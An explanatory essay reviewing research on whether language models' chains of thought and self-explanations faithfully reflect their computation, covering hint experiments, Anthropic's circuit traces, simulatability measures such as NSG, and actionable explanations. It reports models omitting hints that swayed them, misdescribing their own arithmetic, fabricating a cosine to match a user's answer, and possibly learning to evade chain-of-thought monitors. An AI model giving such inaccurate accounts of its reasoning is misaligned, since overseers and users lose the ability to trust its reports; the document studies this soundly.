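The rates also depend on the experiment. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, 20 points more than in Chen and colleagues' experiment. DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's reasoning training, did so only 7% of the time in the same study. In a third experiment, which Young describes, R1 solved logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The rates also vary with how researchers judge whether a text "acknowledges" a hint. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

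Where people look for the acknowledgement matters even more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced, again from 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning text but not in its visible answer. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. A user who sees only the answer would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements, even from a model that usually includes them in its reasoning text.

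The better models in Young's study disclosed most of the hints that affected them, so these results don't justify a general claim that chains of thought are unfaithful. But even at a disclosure rate of 89.9%, about one in ten changed answers comes with reasoning that omits the hint, and a reader cannot tell which ones. The rate also measures only whether the chain mentions the hint. As Barez and colleagues point out, a chain that does so may still include steps that had no effect on the answer, or omit another cause that the researchers didn't plant.

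### How a model added 36 and 59

Hint experiments treat the model as a closed box. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports an attempt to look inside. Researchers at the company had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, and traced the internal components that led to the answer, 95. They found two paths working in parallel:

1. One path estimated the size of the sum. Components that respond to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 pushed towards a total of about 92.
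2. The other path dealt only with the last digits. It had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The two results then combined. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The trace showed no such procedure. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guidance.

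This is good evidence that a model can misdescribe its own method. It is weaker evidence about chains of thought, because the model gave its account only after it had answered. If the model had written out the carrying first, it might have used those steps to reach the answer.

Another example from the same research does involve a chain of thought. The user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model cannot easily calculate that cosine. The trace indicates that it divided the user's 4 by 5, wrote down the result, 0.8, as the cosine, and then multiplied 0.8 by 5 to get 4. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new number.

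The comparison case was a problem the model could solve, which required the square root of 0.64. The trace showed the model computing the square root of 64, and it kept reaching the right result whatever the user suggested. The same model can therefore write one chain of thought that reflects its calculation and another that works backwards from the user's suggested answer, and both look like ordinary arithmetic. This pair of cases is probably the best argument for checking stated reasons against the computation, because a person could not tell the two apart by reading the text more carefully.

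Anthropic says its traces capture only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what they show may come from the tools and not the model. A person needs a few hours to understand the trace of a prompt with only tens of words. The researchers backed up their reading of the cosine case by suppressing the components involved, which moved the model away from 0.8. That is stronger evidence than the trace alone, but it covers only one problem.

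### Can a sequence of steps describe parallel computation?

Barez and colleagues think the mismatch has a deeper cause than training. LLMs are *transformers*, networks in which many components process information at the same time, whereas a chain of thought presents one step after another. To work out 24 ÷ 3, a model might simultaneously recall the memorised result, find it in the 8 times table and carry out something like a division. A chain of thought that describes long division covers at most one of those routes, and the others may have contributed just as much to the answer.

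A model can also have several independent routes to the same answer. If researchers block one, another may take over, which is known in interpretability research as the *Hydra effect*. This redundancy could explain why deleting "144 = 12 × 12" leaves the answer unchanged. The written step might describe a route that the model has but doesn't need.

The evidence for parallel routes is reasonably good, though it comes mostly from small models. Barez and colleagues rely heavily on work by Dutta and colleagues (2024), which studied models such as Llama-2 7B, and they warn that its findings may not carry over to larger models with different training. They expect the problem to persist because large and small models share the same basic architecture. The addition trace gives this some support, since Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, also used parallel paths. But nobody has traced long reasoning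 in a current frontier model in this detail, so their expectation about larger models is an extrapolation.

The argument also has a gap, because parallel computation can be described in sequence. For example, "I estimated that the sum was about 92, separately worked out that it ended in 5, and combined the two" describes both paths in the addition case. The model's reply failed because it described a different method, not because English can't express the right one.

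Barez and colleagues' argument works best as a reason to expect omissions from a chain of thought. One line of text cannot record everything that happens in the network, and they don't ask it to, since a causal abstraction leaves out most of the detail. But if twenty routes each contribute a little to an answer, a readable paragraph will leave some of them out, and a model trained on human explanations will tend to keep the ones people would find sensible. That gives researchers a good reason to test a chain of thought, but it doesn't show that every chain will fail.

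### How many researchers rely on the text

To find out how often researchers treat a chain of thought as a true account of the model, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from between April 2024 and June 2025 whose abstracts mentioned the technique. GPT-4o read excerpts from each paper and assigned it to one of five levels:

| Level | How the paper treats the chain of thought | Share of papers |
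|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | No claim that it makes the model interpretable, or only a passing phrase | 63.1% |
| 2 | Shows it to people as an explanation, but nothing else in the paper depends on that | 15.2% |
| 3 | Uses it as an account of the computation in the main method, for example to diagnose errors | 18.6% |
| 4 | Relies on it for safety, or to argue that a system is fit for use | 3.1% |

Levels 3 and 4 together account for 21.7% of papers. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37), while in law and finance it was 3 of 13. The monthly share did not decline, even though evidence of unfaithfulness accumulated over the period.

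The 21.7% figure is probably too high. When Barez and colleagues labelled 100 random papers by hand, without seeing GPT-4o's labels, they disagreed with 10 of its level 3 or 4 labels. If the sample resembled the full collection, GPT-4o would have given about 22 of the 100 papers those labels, so nearly half would have been wrong by the human standard. Most of the disputed papers used chains of thought in their method, for example as a training signal, but made no explicit claim about interpretability. The true share could be closer to one in eight, unless GPT-4o also missed papers that belonged at those levels.

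The medical figure deserves more weight than its small sample suggests, because Barez and colleagues added further automatic and manual checks for the three high-stakes fields. Some of the medical systems they describe write out a diagnosis step by step, which their developers say makes them more transparent. Such a system might take a CT scan, estimate the likelihood of lung cancer and give reasons that follow clinical guidelines. If the estimate actually depends on a spurious feature of the images, a doctor reading those reasons will not see the fault.

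Barez and colleagues also surveyed 276 papers with interpretability as a central goal. Of these, 165 did not use chains of thought, and only 20 used them as the means of interpretation. Over-reliance on chains of thought seems to be more of a problem among people who build applications than among interpretability specialists.

### What they propose

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers and developers not treat a chain of thought as sufficient for interpretability without additional verification. They recommend adopting rigorous tests of whether it is faithful, developing new ones where necessary, and reporting the results alongside any claim that the chain of thought makes a model interpretable.

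Barez and colleagues suggest starting with tests that use hints and edits to the reasoning text, which require no access to the model's internals. With access, researchers could link each written step to activity inside the network and suppress that activity to see whether the answer changes. Because this takes a lot of resources, they suggest using the results to train a less demanding *verifier*, a second model that learns to tell chains of thought that produced an answer from plausible ones that did not. The verifier would have to do this from the wording. Judging by the arithmetic with 0.8, this could be difficult, and Barez and colleagues say it is an open question whether such verifiers learn meaningful patterns.

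The proposals don't set a passing score. Barez and colleagues leave open which tests a developer should run and what guarantees the results should provide. To comply, a hospital could report that its model mentioned 80% of planted hints, but it would not know whether that was good enough. The reporting rule would still be useful, because readers would know that the model had failed to mention the other 20%.

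They want people to keep using chains of thought for communication and for monitoring, where a person or program reads the text for signs that a model is planning something harmful. Monitoring works if the text reveals harmful plans often enough, even if it omits much else. But if developers reward models for text that looks harmless to the monitor, the models can learn to write such text while continuing to misbehave.

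### Steps that do some of the work

One reply is that this criticism fits easy questions better than hard ones. A model can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, so it doesn't need whatever it writes about the sum. On a long problem, it may need its written intermediate results, in which case the text is part of the computation. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to people thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. The comparison applies only to systems that use the text in this way. If someone extracts a chain of thought from a system that reasons without one, that text plays no role in the system's answer.

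Barez and colleagues accept much of this and conclude that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task. But a task's difficulty alone does not reliably indicate whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found cases on competition mathematics, without planted hints, in which models made an illogical leap, reached the correct answer and never acknowledged the leap.

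The same study checked whether the models could recognise the leaps as illogical in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 of its questions where humans had verified a leap. But it also flagged 40 of its other 56 questions, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems that the model could tell good steps from bad.

There is also evidence that written steps can help for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, although this worked best with special training. Each extra token gives the network another round of computation, so some of the improvement in accuracy may come from that computation rather than from the written reasoning.

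A step in the stated reasoning can mislead even if it affects the answer. In the cosine problem, the model may well have used the 0.8 to write its final 4, but the 0.8 came from the user.

### How complete does an explanation have to be?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make the most direct reply to the hint experiments in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argue that a chain of thought may be incomplete without being unfaithful when it omits a hint, because any readable account has to leave something out and what remains can still be accurate.

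They first reproduced the usual result. Three small models received hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by an option. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention it. Zaman and Srivastava then asked whether those silent chains had contributed to the change. They separated two effects of the hint on the probability of the hinted answer. Let *p*(question, chain) be that probability for a given question and chain of thought:

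- direct effect = *p*(question with hint, original chain) − *p*(original question, original chain)
- indirect effect = *p*(original question, chain written after the hint) − *p*(original question, original chain)

Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint but keeping the original chain raises it to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Leaving the hint out but inserting the chain that the model wrote with the hint raises it to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35. In this invented case, the hint affects the answer more through the chain than directly, even though the chain never mentions the professor.

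With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect clearly above zero for all three models on all three question sets. They found similar effects in several tests on larger models, but for one kind of hint, the chains written by Qwen-3-32B made the hinted answer less likely. The program that decided whether a chain mentioned the hint found only 31% of the mentions, so they repeated some of their other tests on chains that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

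Another experiment by Zaman and Srivastava is less persuasive. They sampled many chains for each question and measured the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this reached almost 90% with 16 samples. They take the rise as a sign that the model's explanations are incomplete rather than false. But the chance of at least one mention cannot fall as the number of samples grows. If each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would already give 89%, whereas a loan applicant receives only one explanation.

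The indirect effects are good evidence that these chains influence the model's answers, but they do not show that a reader learns why the model answered as it did. If Elmfield leads the model to write a paragraph about rent and missed payments, and that paragraph makes a refusal more likely, the paragraph has helped cause the refusal. The applicant will still draw the wrong conclusion from it and pay off her cards. Zaman and Srivastava have shown that the answer causally depends on the chain, but Barez and colleagues also require an explanation to be complete, and an explanation ought to include a cause like Elmfield.

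An explanation that is incomplete, or even unfaithful to the model's computation, can still be useful for some purposes. A model may reach the right diagnosis by matching a patient to similar cases in its training data, and then justify it from textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook argument and accept the diagnosis on that basis. But the argument won't help the hospital predict when the model will fail, because the failures will depend on how the model matches patients to cases.

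The last objection is that people also misstate their reasons, so it may be unfair to demand more of a model. Barez and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who showed that people often give plausible but inaccurate reasons for their own behaviour. But they answer that people's accounts in critical fields face other checks, such as documents and licensing. They add that training can teach a model to keep its aims out of its text, and that researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways that would be unacceptable with a person.

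The comparison with people supports checking a model's stated reasons against its computation more than it supports the objection. A bank that suspected a loan officer of turning down applicants from a particular district would compare his decisions across districts rather than rely on the reasons he gave. With a model, the bank can go further and submit the same application again with only the district changed.

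## The case for explanations that predict behaviour

Resubmitting the loan application with a different district also tests the explanation. Anyone who believed the bank's paragraph about missed payments and rent would expect a second refusal, because neither has changed, but the model would approve the loan. The explanation therefore leads to a wrong prediction, and finding this out doesn't require looking inside the network.

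Mayne and colleagues' general standard is that someone who reads a faithful explanation should get better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions.

Judging explanations by how well they predict a model's behaviour has several advantages. The test works on closed models because it needs only their answers. It gives partial credit, so an explanation that names the main cause but omits many small ones can still score well, and researchers don't have to decide beforehand how complete an explanation must be. It also holds free-text explanations to the standard researchers already apply to LIME and SHAP, which is to predict the model's behaviour around a single input.

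Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) also argue in *ALMANACS* that a fully faithful and complete explanation would let a reader predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. An explanation that doesn't help a competent reader do this is therefore either not fully faithful or not complete. An explanation that does help may still lack either property, and most objections to this view start from that possibility.

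### From the same question to a new one

*Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs after reading an explanation. Researchers used to test it on the same input that the explanation was about, which is too easy. A reader of the bank's paragraph can guess "refuse" just from its closing suggestion that the applicant would struggle with repayments.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's explanation helps readers predict its answers to new inputs, a property they called *counterfactual simulatability*. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, both answers are correct, but the explanation was misleading.

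GPT-4 was similarly inconsistent about food in Casablanca. Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT there, it answered yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people rarely eat pork. That explanation would pass a fact-check, but it suggests that pork belly would also be hard to find in Casablanca. When asked, GPT-4 said it was not.

Chen and colleagues ran the test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with yes/no questions that require several facts. For each explanation, language models wrote ten follow-up questions, and crowdworkers judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each. If it did, the question counted towards two scores:

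- *Precision* is the share of these questions on which the model gave the answer that the crowdworkers expected.
- *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between the questions, so an explanation scores higher if it applies to a wider variety of cases.

Precision was between 77% and 84%, on questions where random guessing would get about half right. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues forced models to justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

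Their most important result is that precision had almost no correlation with how plausible crowdworkers found the explanations (0.01, compared with 0.39 between different crowdworkers' ratings). If that holds generally, training models to write explanations that people approve of will not make the explanations any better at predicting behaviour.

### The hummingbird and the dollar bill

A weakness in this version of the test appears in one of the demonstrations Chen and colleagues gave to the language models that wrote the follow-up questions. The first question is whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a single pea on it. The answer is no, because the hummingbird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1. The follow-up is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill, and the predicted answer is yes, because a dollar bill also weighs about a gram.

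But the explanation doesn't mention dollar bills. Mayne and colleagues point out that the observer has to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs. If the model has the weight wrong, it will answer no, and its answer will count against the explanation even though the model applied exactly the reasoning it stated.

Chen and colleagues knew about this kind of problem. They told crowdworkers to use ordinary human knowledge for anything the explanation didn't cover, because testing the model's knowledge for every question would take too long. The rule is sensible for a study, but it means that precision partly measures whether the model's factual knowledge matches the crowdworkers'.

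An explanation can also improve predictions just by teaching the subject, without describing the model. Mills and colleagues give the example of a model that answers most calculus questions correctly. A short calculus lesson would help an observer predict its answers, even if the lesson's writer had never seen the model. They therefore used questions without an objective answer, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions, and added a control condition in which the predictor, GPT-4, got no explanations.

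Averaged over twelve topics, none of the explanation methods tested beat the control, in which observers saw no explanation. The methods included free-text reasons written by the model itself. Both models were small (3 and 7 billion parameters) and are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Later work needed the same control, because 80% precision means little unless we know how well observers do without the explanation.

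### Normalised simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues put these pieces together in a measure called *normalised simulatability gain* (NSG). With a heart patient as the example, it works like this:

1. The model under test, called the *reference model*, reads a description of a patient, decides whether he has heart disease and explains why.
2. The researchers choose a counterfactual, which is another patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two features, such as age.
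3. A second model, the *predictor*, reads about both patients and sees the reference model's answer for the first. It predicts the reference model's answer for the second.
4. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
5. The reference model gives its actual answer for the second patient, and the researchers mark both predictions.

Over many pairs, this produces two accuracies, which go into the formula:

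NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right on 70% of the pairs without explanations and 80% with them. The gain is 0.10. The largest possible gain was 0.30, because the predictor was wrong on 30% of the pairs without explanations. NSG is therefore 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33, which is a third of the possible improvement. A score of 1 would mean the predictor made no errors with the explanations, 0 would mean they did not change its accuracy, and a negative score would mean they lowered it.

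Using existing records avoids much of the hummingbird problem, because the second patient has the same kinds of features as the first, and the explanation could have covered them. Existing records also prevent impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method that edits one feature at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at or after 40.

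### What the explanations were worth

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 reference models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They drew 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. Three datasets are medical (heart disease, diabetes and the recurrence of breast cancer). The other four cover employees who may quit, incomes in the 1994 US census, customers who may open a term deposit, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars with failed brakes. The results are averages over five predictor models.

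Explanations helped for every reference model. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The table shows ten of the models. Its last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, which Mayne and colleagues call *highly misleading*.

| Reference model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | NSG (%) | Highly misleading (%) |
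|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
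| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Very small models explain their own behaviour poorly, but above a modest size, larger models do not always give better explanations. Claude Opus 4.5 scores below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (33.8%), and letting models reason for longer made little difference.

The later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, may make a model's explanations more useful for predicting its behaviour. NSG mostly rose during these stages in Olmo 3, a model family whose developers released versions from each stage of training. This is mildly encouraging after Chen and colleagues' result on plausibility, though it comes from one model family.

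The explanations helped even when the models performed poorly. No model got more than 61% of the heart disease diagnoses right, but the explanations still helped predictors anticipate the models' diagnoses, including the wrong ones. A hospital deciding whether to use a model would want its explanations to do this.

NSG depends more on the subject than on the model. Averaged over all the reference models, it was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Some models' explanations of their moral choices made their behaviour harder to predict. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored −30.4%.

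### The car that stayed on course

In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a concrete barrier, killing its four male passengers, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The men and women have the same professions. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. Its explanation was that swerving would create a new danger for people outside the car, and that keeping to the current course is "generally preferred over swerving".

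Mayne and colleagues then swapped the sexes, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing. The explanation implies that the car should still hit the barrier, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, and its explanation also appealed to a principle against actively harming people.

In both versions, the men die. That pattern would make sense if the victims' sex determined the choice, but neither explanation of the first choice mentions sex. One pair of answers can't prove that sex was the reason, since models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues measured how much this randomness matters for two models. A predictor that always gave Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% that the model's explanations achieved. For Gemma 3 27B, such a predictor would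 have reached 91.0%. Most of the shortfall therefore has some cause other than randomness.

In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. The wider data therefore suggest that models struggle to describe how they weigh the factors most relevant to the task, but don't show that models hide their social biases.

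### Do the older tests stop working?

Mayne and colleagues also claim that researchers need a new test because the old ones are becoming less informative. A hint experiment yields evidence only when the hint changes the answer. If a future model ignores 98 of 100 planted hints, its disclosure rate will be based on only two cases. Tests for unacknowledged leaps in reasoning similarly have fewer cases to examine as models make fewer errors. In its document on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic conceded that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

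Counterfactual prediction still applies as models improve, because it doesn't depend on a weakness that developers are trying to remove. However capable a model becomes, its answer about a heart patient should sometimes change if the patient is thirty years older.

This argument is sound as a forecast, but the signal hasn't vanished everywhere. Hints still changed thousands of answers from the open-weight models in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*. Unlike NSG, hint tests also let a researcher plant a cause that the model has an incentive to leave out, such as information it should not have used. Mayne and colleagues leave open how faithfulness in harmless settings relates to faithfulness in models actively trying to conceal their reasoning.

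NSG may also become less informative as predictors improve. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest predictor, was right 79.4% of the time without explanations and 84.2% with them, while Qwen 3 32B went from 65.0% to 76.9%. These gains are about 23% and 34% of the possible improvement, so normalising doesn't remove the difference. If better predictors continue to benefit less from explanations, NSG scores will fall even if the explanations stay equally good.

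### Predicting the answer without knowing the cause

The most serious objection is that an observer can predict a model correctly from a false account of it. Suppose almost everyone in the bank's files who lives in Elmfield has also missed card payments. The model refuses them because of where they live, but its explanations give the missed payments as the reason. Someone who believes the explanations will still predict its decisions correctly nearly every time.

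An applicant from Elmfield with a clean record would expose the error, as would one from elsewhere with missed payments. Mayne and colleagues' method can use such applicants if the records include them. But it draws its counterfactuals from existing records because these preserve the natural correlations between features, and those correlations make a false explanation look good. An artificial edit that changes only the district is less realistic but better at exposing the error.

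Part of the measured gain may also have little to do with the reasons in the text. Without explanations, all five predictors predicted too often that the answer would change. For example, gpt-oss-20b predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the reference model had kept its answer, and the explanations reduced this to 18.2%. Mayne and colleagues reasonably count this as the explanations correcting a bias in the predictors. But any text that made predictors expect the same answer more often would produce some of the same gain, and explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped almost as much as the reference model's own.

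So an NSG of 1 would mean that predictors made no mistakes on the chosen neighbours. It would not make an explanation "perfectly faithful", in Mayne and colleagues' phrase. The result would be useful, and may be enough for many users, but it would describe behaviour only near one input. NSG fell when Mayne and colleagues allowed the second case to differ from the first in more features.

The averages also don't show how often explanations do harm. If a predictor's accuracy rises from 70% to 80% over 100 predictions, the explanations may have corrected ten predictions and spoiled none, or corrected twenty and spoiled ten. The "highly misleading" cases give only a rough idea of the damage, because the definition doesn't require that the predictors were right before they read the explanation. Mayne and colleagues accept that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.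 An applicant cares about the explanation she received, and she can't tell from the model's score whether it was a bad one.

### Beyond tables

Most of the evidence comes from tables converted into sentences, with a handful of features and two possible answers. Mayne and colleagues tried one dataset of ordinary text, a collection of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. One question describes a professor and a truck driver who are raising money for a community centre and asks which of them is incompetent. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with around 35% for both on the main data. The drop may be due to the format, or to the subject, since the moral dilemmas also scored low.

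Generated text is harder still, because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) predict its contents instead. They split an explanation into small units, such as "include the key event". If a new article reports the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, this unit implies that the summary should mention the ceremony. Precision is the share of units that appear in the new output.

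Human annotators found a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 for GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries, but only 0.51 to 0.59 for its answers to medical questions from the public. Medical advice can depend on a single detail. Someone with chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up properly, but if they add that they have started taking a caffeine supplement, the advice may be to stop taking it. A reader could not predict the second answer from the explanation of the first.

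The medical figures are also less reliable. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. Of the 90 medical follow-ups, 52 contained everything needed to apply the explanation. Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that the method is better suited to tasks that depend on skill than to tasks that depend on knowledge.

Even the good result for news needs a control. Almost any summary mentions the key event, so a reader could have predicted that without an explanation. These precision scores can't separate what the explanation contributed from what readers already knew about summaries. NSG's baseline was meant to solve this problem.

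### When people make the predictions

In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, both the explainers and the observers are language models, so the experiments don't test whether people benefit. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether explanations help both human and language-model observers. They used the same yes/no questions as Chen and colleagues, but with a no-explanation condition.

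Explanations raised a weaker observer model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The 28 human volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers, improved from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is an NSG of about 5% by Mayne and colleagues' formula. The comparison is rough because the questions differ and GPT-4 is an old model, but it gives little reason to assume that people benefit from explanations as much as predictor models do.

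The human result, which Hong and Roth present as an improvement, is a gain of 2 points among so few people that it could easily be noise. The gain also depended on who wrote the follow-up questions and how. It was 6 points when the follow-up added relevant facts to the original question, but on questions written by GPT-3.5, people did 2 points worse with explanations than without.

Model observers were poor substitutes for the volunteers, matching their yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with crowdworkers about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with each other. But their crowdworkers had passed an exam and were judging what an explanation implied, a narrower task than guessing what a model will do.

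The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy changed far less. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail. One wrote that the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, so the model would judge police officers' work to be dangerous. A loan officer who responded the same way would feel much surer about which applicants the model would refuse, but would be hardly any better at identifying them.

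## The case for explanations people can act on

Hong and Roth's volunteers only had to predict what GPT-4 would answer. The woman who wants to borrow £12,000 has to choose between reapplying, asking for less, complaining and trying another bank. An explanation is worth little to her unless it helps her make that choice.

Some researchers therefore start from the decision a person has to make and work back to the explanation she needs. Their best argument is that an explanation can meet the other standards and still help no one. "Units in the middle layers respond to the district name" may be perfectly faithful, and "the model refuses most files like yours" would help her predict the model's next answer, but neither helps her decide what to do next.

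### Four people with different decisions

Suppose the bank starts to suspect that something is wrong with its model. At least four people now want an explanation.

The developer has to find and fix the fault, so she needs to know how the model treats district names in general, not only in one refusal, and which training records caused this. She can work with technical output.

The loan officer must decide whether to follow or override the model on a single application, so he needs reasons in the terms he works with, such as income and rent. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, describe a similar case in which a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features and has no use for a list of pixels.

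The applicant wants to know what she could change, or whether she has grounds to contest the decision.

The auditor wants to know whether the bank treats districts fairly, and may not need an explanation of any single refusal. Calderon and Reichart (2024) point out in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* that a regulator might only have to confirm that a model performs about equally well for two groups.

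Calderon and Reichart describe such differences partly in terms of scope. A *local* explanation covers one output, which is what the applicant and the loan officer need. A *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour in general, which suits the auditor and often the developer. They also distinguish extracting facts about a system from explaining it, which requires communicating those facts in terms the audience understands. By that definition, a list of SHAP scores becomes an explanation only when someone presents it and says how to read it.

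Calderon and Reichart looked for evidence that needs differ by comparing the methods researchers in different fields use. They retrieved 14,676 papers and used a language model to select and classify about 2,000 relevant ones. Local explanations made up 66.5% of the healthcare papers but only 25% of those in neuroscience, where scientists want to understand cognition in general. Explanations of a model's internal components were about five times as common within NLP as outside it.

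This is weak evidence about needs, because it shows what researchers chose, not what patients or borrowers wanted. Calderon and Reichart think many people outside NLP use SHAP and LIME because the software is familiar and easy to use. Among papers from 2023 and 2024 outside NLP, natural-language explanations accounted for 6.2% where the researchers did not use an LLM and 48.7% where they did. Convenience probably explains this difference too. Calderon and Reichart find the rapid adoption concerning because the reliability of such explanations is still disputed.

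### What counts as acting on an explanation

"Actionability" should mean more than that people found an explanation helpful. Writing about research on models' workings in general, Orgad and colleagues call such work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards a goal outside the research. An action counts only if the person would not have taken it otherwise. If a loan officer likes an explanation but would have approved the loan without it, his approval does not count.

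They rate work on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely the work specifies an action, and *validation* is how much evidence there is that the action helps. "The model's use of place names may raise fairness concerns" is low on both. "Remove the district from the file" is concrete but untested. If the bank removes it, retrains the model and finds that refusals in Elmfield fall while defaults stay the same, the work is high on both.

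The validation should include a comparison with simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers too often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods. They cite a benchmark in which prompting and further training often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods. For a self-explanation, the obvious comparison is the model's answer without an explanation.

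An older line of research, called *algorithmic recourse*, focuses on the people affected by a decision. It counts an explanation as actionable if it helps someone understand what would have to change for a different outcome, such as a higher income. This standard has to be applied with care. Telling the applicant to move out of Elmfield is concrete advice that would get her the loan, but she would do better to complain. Telling her to keep up with her card payments sounds far more reasonable, but following that advice would not change the model's decision.

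The main objection is that nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful, so curiosity should guide research. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work is valuable and ask only that actionability become a common yardstick. The field still falls short of even that modest standard. At a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who flagged them as not actionable enough.

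Barez was lead author on the case for verifying chains of thought and also co-wrote this paper, so at least one researcher finds the two views compatible.

### Three uses for self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues apply the idea to text that models write about their own answers. They call such text highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially highly actionable. They distrust the usual measures of plausibility and faithfulness, and prefer to ask how a model's ability to justify decisions might be useful.

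One use of language models is to put technical explanations into plain words. A language model could turn the bank's list, "Elmfield 0.65, missed payments 0.15", into "Your address accounted for most of the increase in the model's probability of refusal, and your missed payments for a small part." But it might also add "because people in Elmfield default more often", which nobody has measured. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that language models can omit, over-interpret or invent causal claims, and recommend restrictive prompts, fixed output formats and a verification step. For example, a program could check that the text mentions every factor with a large score and no others.

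This seems the safest of their proposals, because a separate method produces the content and the model only puts it into words. But calling the result a self-explanation is a stretch, since a different language model could do the translation just as well.

Their second use is to give arguments to a human who makes the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that a medical model could present the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. For an invented patient with sudden chest pain and breathlessness, the model lists a ten-hour flight two days earlier and a swollen left calf as evidence for a blood clot in the lung, and a high fever and a cough that began before the flight as evidence for pneumonia. The doctor examines the calf, checks the temperature chart and orders a scan.

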